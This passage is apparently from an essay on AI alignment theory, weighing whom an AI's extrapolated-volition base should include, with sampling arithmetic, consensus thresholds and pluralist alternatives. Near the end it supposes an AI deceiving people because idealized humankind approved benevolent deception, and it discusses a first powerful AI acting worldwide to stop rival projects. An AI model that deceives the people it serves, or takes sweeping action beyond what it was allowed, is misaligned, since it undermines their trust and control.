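Arbital defends using everyone alive as the base on the grounds that it is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. This base includes everyone in the current political process. Leaving out infants or uncontacted tribes would be inconsiderate, complicate the boundary, and might offend their relatives.

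The dead are harder to leave out on these grounds. Arbital admits that some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to AI, and that their wishes would probably be less alien than those of any other excluded group. It replies that the living can choose to include the physicist Leo Szilard, and that if they don't, he won't rise from the grave to rebuke them. That is a weak reason, since an infant can't rebuke anyone either. A better reason is that the dead won't have to live under the AI, but this makes membership depend on being affected by the AI rather than on being alive.

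A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that "everyone alive" is an obvious choice and lists other options. A designer could weight people by their influence, include everyone who has ever lived, or include every creature whose volition an AI can plausibly extrapolate. A parent of many children might want to count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter calls these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives.

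The commenter is right that obviousness can't determine which base to choose, but one of two equally natural boundaries can still be better justified. "Count people by their current influence" is as easy to state as "count people equally", but its supporters must explain why a rich person should have more say over how everyone lives.

The all-affected principle gives the best reason for including people, but it's hard to apply literally to an AI that could shape the whole future. Yudkowsky speaks of trillions of future lives or more. If a trillion future people counted equally with the 8 billion alive now, the living would have less than 1 percent of the say. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the designer's guesses about what future people want, and the AI's own actions would affect who those people are. Yudkowsky thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to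 people alive now, as long as later generations can rethink them. A designer who accepts this could use the living as the base and forbid the AI to do anything that later people couldn't undo.

Contributors can reasonably refuse to let their work produce something monstrous, and the yes-or-no vote in Arbital's three-stage process lets them do so. But building a machine doesn't entitle them to decide how other people live. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

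For an AI that affects the whole world, then, the best practical base seems to be everyone alive on a stated date, because they will live with what the AI does. By the same reasoning, the base for an AI that runs one town's buses would be the people who use the buses or share the roads with them.

### What could settle a dispute over the boundary

For the reasons given earlier, neither voting nor comparing how well each group's members agree can settle which boundary is right. Facts can settle part of the dispute, such as whether the AI's actions will reach a certain group, or whether an ant has anything an AI could extrapolate. The rest depends on arguments about why people should have a say at all.

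The designer can also check whether the choice of boundary changes what the AI does. Suppose the AI measures coherence under every seriously proposed boundary and acts only on wishes that pass under all of them. Opposition counts double, so a wish needs more than two-thirds support. If ending a disease has the support of 97 percent of living people, 96 percent when people are weighted by influence, and 98 percent when the base includes modelled future people, it passes under all three boundaries and nobody needs to choose among them. If the corresponding figures for building on the Moon are 72, 80 and 55 percent, the AI doesn't build there, because the wish fails when modelled future people are included.

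An extra boundary here can only reduce what the AI does, unlike an extra attempt in a search for agreement. But someone can invent a boundary, such as "members of my sect", just to block a wish. Someone must therefore decide beforehand which proposed boundaries are serious, and that brings back part of the dispute.

### Drawing the base by lot

A random sample makes modelling cheaper, but it isn't a ground for membership, because the organizers must already know whom to draw from. For a sample of 1,000 people in which a share $p$ holds some wish, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

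$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1{,}000}},$$

which is about 3 percentage points when $p$ is 0.6. The margin is practically the same whether the sample represents a city or the whole world. Halving it takes four times as many people.

| People drawn | Margin for a 60 percent share | Chance of missing a group of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of missing a group of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 37% | 90% |
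| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 2% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | under 0.01% | 37% |

To avoid missing small groups, the organizers could draw extra people from them, then give those people less weight so that each group's total influence matches its share of the population. This would show more accurately what those groups want. But somebody has to list the groups first, and a group left off the list could still be missed.

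The margin of error also matters when support is close to the threshold. If 65 percent of the population support a wish that needs two-thirds, an AI that samples 1,000 people will wrongly pass it about 14 percent of the time. The AI could require 70 percent support in the sample. A wish with exactly two-thirds support would then pass little more than 1 percent of the time, but a wish with 68 percent support would be blocked about nine times in ten.

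Sampling may save less work than these figures suggest. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to extrapolate people as if each made decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people would influence one another as they learned and matured. To extrapolate a thousand strangers properly, the AI might have to model their families, friends and opponents too, at least roughly.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest that assemblies chosen by lot could also represent the values of citizens, professions or subcultures. These assemblies would map where groups differ instead of imposing a majority view. A designer could use one to hear objections to a proposed boundary before settling on it.

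### When a fixed base disagrees

Once the people are fixed, disagreement among them can change only what the AI does. The mildest response is for the AI to do only what they can all accept. Arbital compares this to fetching juice for two people when you can bring only one kind. You look for a nonpoisonous juice that both like. If there isn't one, you look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. The coin flip is fair because neither person loses much, but it would be a terrible way to choose if one of them had a severe allergy.

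Where people want incompatible things, the AI can leave the choice to them. Yudkowsky says that if extrapolation leads to several stable outcomes, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open", or keep several good-enough futures available instead of picking one. Suppose half the base wants to settle other planets and half wants to leave them untouched. Waiting a century keeps both futures possible, whereas settling now would rule out leaving the planets untouched. Waiting isn't neutral, though, because people who hoped to emigrate will die before they can.

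Yudkowsky would also require less consensus to prevent something than to steer humankind towards something specific. In his example, our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't make people eat cheesecake now, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

A simple version of this rule multiplies opposition by five when the AI would steer people and by one when it would only prevent something. A wish that 70 percent support and 30 percent oppose then scores $70 - 150 = -80$ as steering and $70 - 30 = 40$ as prevention. However, a majority can describe nearly any interference as prevention, including a ban on a minority's festival. Yudkowsky's version limits this somewhat by requiring more consensus the wider the range of futures the AI would rule out. A designer could limit it further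 by using the lower standard only against irreversible harm. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building in rules of this kind, because a requirement to compromise might make it too hard to replace a bad starting rule with a better one.

If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess. In Yudkowsky's design, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. He insists that if the attempt fails, it must fail "visibly and safely". Visibility also matters for the choice of base, because a designer whose failure is public can't quietly try again with a group more likely to agree.

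A complete failure to find agreement would probably point to a faulty method. If the AI reports that people don't coherently want to avoid being turned into paperclips, then according to Arbital, the programmers probably picked a silly way to work out what people want. They should correct the method and continue to extrapolate the same people's values.

### The cost of waiting while others act

An AI that so often waits may seem irresponsible if a careless project is about to launch something worse. Yudkowsky expected many "meddling dabblers", as he called them, and expected cheaper computing to make each attempt easier. He thought most of those who succeeded would kill everyone.

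A more selective base would do little to speed up the careful project. Yudkowsky ranks choosing a good purpose for an AI as about midway in theoretical difficulty. He thinks the hard part is designing a system of goals that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species, and that task is no easier with sixty people in the base than with a hundred.

Arbital also proposes using the first powerful AI for a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and extrapolating people's volition only with a later one. This leaves time to choose a base properly, but a task large enough to stop every dangerous project would affect the whole world. The AI's builders would have to justify the task as an emergency measure, and that justification wouldn't extend to anything they did afterwards.

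The broadest base might still agree on averting disasters. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that such agreement would help much. They argue that a goal such as preventing human extinction divides people as soon as someone makes it concrete. People disagree about which costs are acceptable and which parts of human life are essential, and many cultures put sacred values above survival.

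Some of this disagreement disappears if the AI asks whether people prefer an option to doing nothing, rather than whether they think it is the best one. Suppose nearly everyone in a base of a hundred wants to prevent a pandemic, but only 45 name vaccines as the best method. If the AI treats the other 55 as opponents, and each opponent counts double, vaccines score $45 - 110 = -65$. But if 85 people would prefer vaccines to letting the pandemic happen, the score is $85 - 30 = 55$, and the AI can act.

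In other cases the fixed base will stay divided, and the AI will allow harm that a selected base of wise people would have prevented. Whether accepting this harm is justified depends on how often designers who trust their own selection would choose wise people, and nobody has a record to judge that by.

### Proposals without a single coherent target

Some researchers think that an AI shouldn't look for one coherent set of wishes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defends the view that people's objectives really differ, and that societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts. It contrasts this with a view it associates with Yudkowsky, that people share a deep objective they may not yet have discovered and disagree because of misunderstanding.

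On the second view, an AI would try to behave appropriately in each setting, as a moderator applies different standards to a comedy forum and a technical support forum. It would learn these standards partly from people's approval and disapproval. This approach avoids choosing one base for everything, but each community still has to decide whose disapproval counts. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can also stabilize bad behavior. In segregated Alabama, for example, people who broke the rules met plenty of social disapproval.

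The 2025 paper turns this theory into a design. Communities would customize the AIs they use, within limits set by society, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. But Leibo and colleagues describe how a community's norms can affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Their design relies on courts, legislatures and negotiation to manage such conflicts, so the problem of whom to include moves from the AI's base to the membership of these institutions. This is somewhat better, because no AI designer chose the institutions' members and people can already challenge the institutions. But existing institutions also leave people out, and there is no world legislature to govern an AI that affects every country.

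*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that even a system that represents many values has to choose a single policy when it acts. If the values conflict, it can weight them, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human each time. Whoever sets the weights or answers the question then has much of the power that choosing the base would have given them.

Other proposals set a minimum standard and allow different values above it. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would make competence the AI's objective, within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI could adapt its language and manners to each culture, as well as its advice on real trade-offs such as growth against conservation, but it could never fall below this minimum. Kazeev and Phan object that Yudkowsky's proposal makes what idealized humankind wants the final test. An AI following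 his proposal might deceive people if idealized humankind approved of benevolent deception, whereas an AI following theirs would refuse.

The floor removes the boundary choice from some questions, such as whether a vaccine works, because nobody needs to decide whose opinion counts on them. Kazeev and Phan grant that their commitment to outside benchmarks comes from a particular tradition, but argue that the benchmarks themselves don't depend on what any population prefers.

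Kazeev and Phan want the floor to keep an AI from endorsing violence against children, and report that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. But such punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness alone doesn't rule it out. Accuracy requires the AI to tell parents about the harm. Someone must still weigh the child's welfare against the parents' authority to decide whether the AI should also refuse to help them. Kazeev and Phan accept that people can contest where the floor ends, and would publish each version of it for affected communities to challenge.

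Laukkonen and colleagues combine safety requirements with many locally written ideas of a good life. They ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define human flourishing, and leave the question unresolved. Communities could copy a set of values, change it and leave the original group. A parent might buy a package of values for a child's AI tutor from an educational charity.

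Choice of this kind works well when an AI affects only the people who chose it. It works less well for the child, who didn't choose the package, and hardly at all for people downstream of a dam. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the task as navigating the overlapping and sometimes conflicting values of an AI's principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. A designer who takes this approach still has to say who the principals are. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) observes that pluralist approaches replace one contested target with many. It cites a proposal by Kasirzadeh that would also specify who has the authority to choose in which context. For the dam, that means deciding whether the people downstream get to choose.
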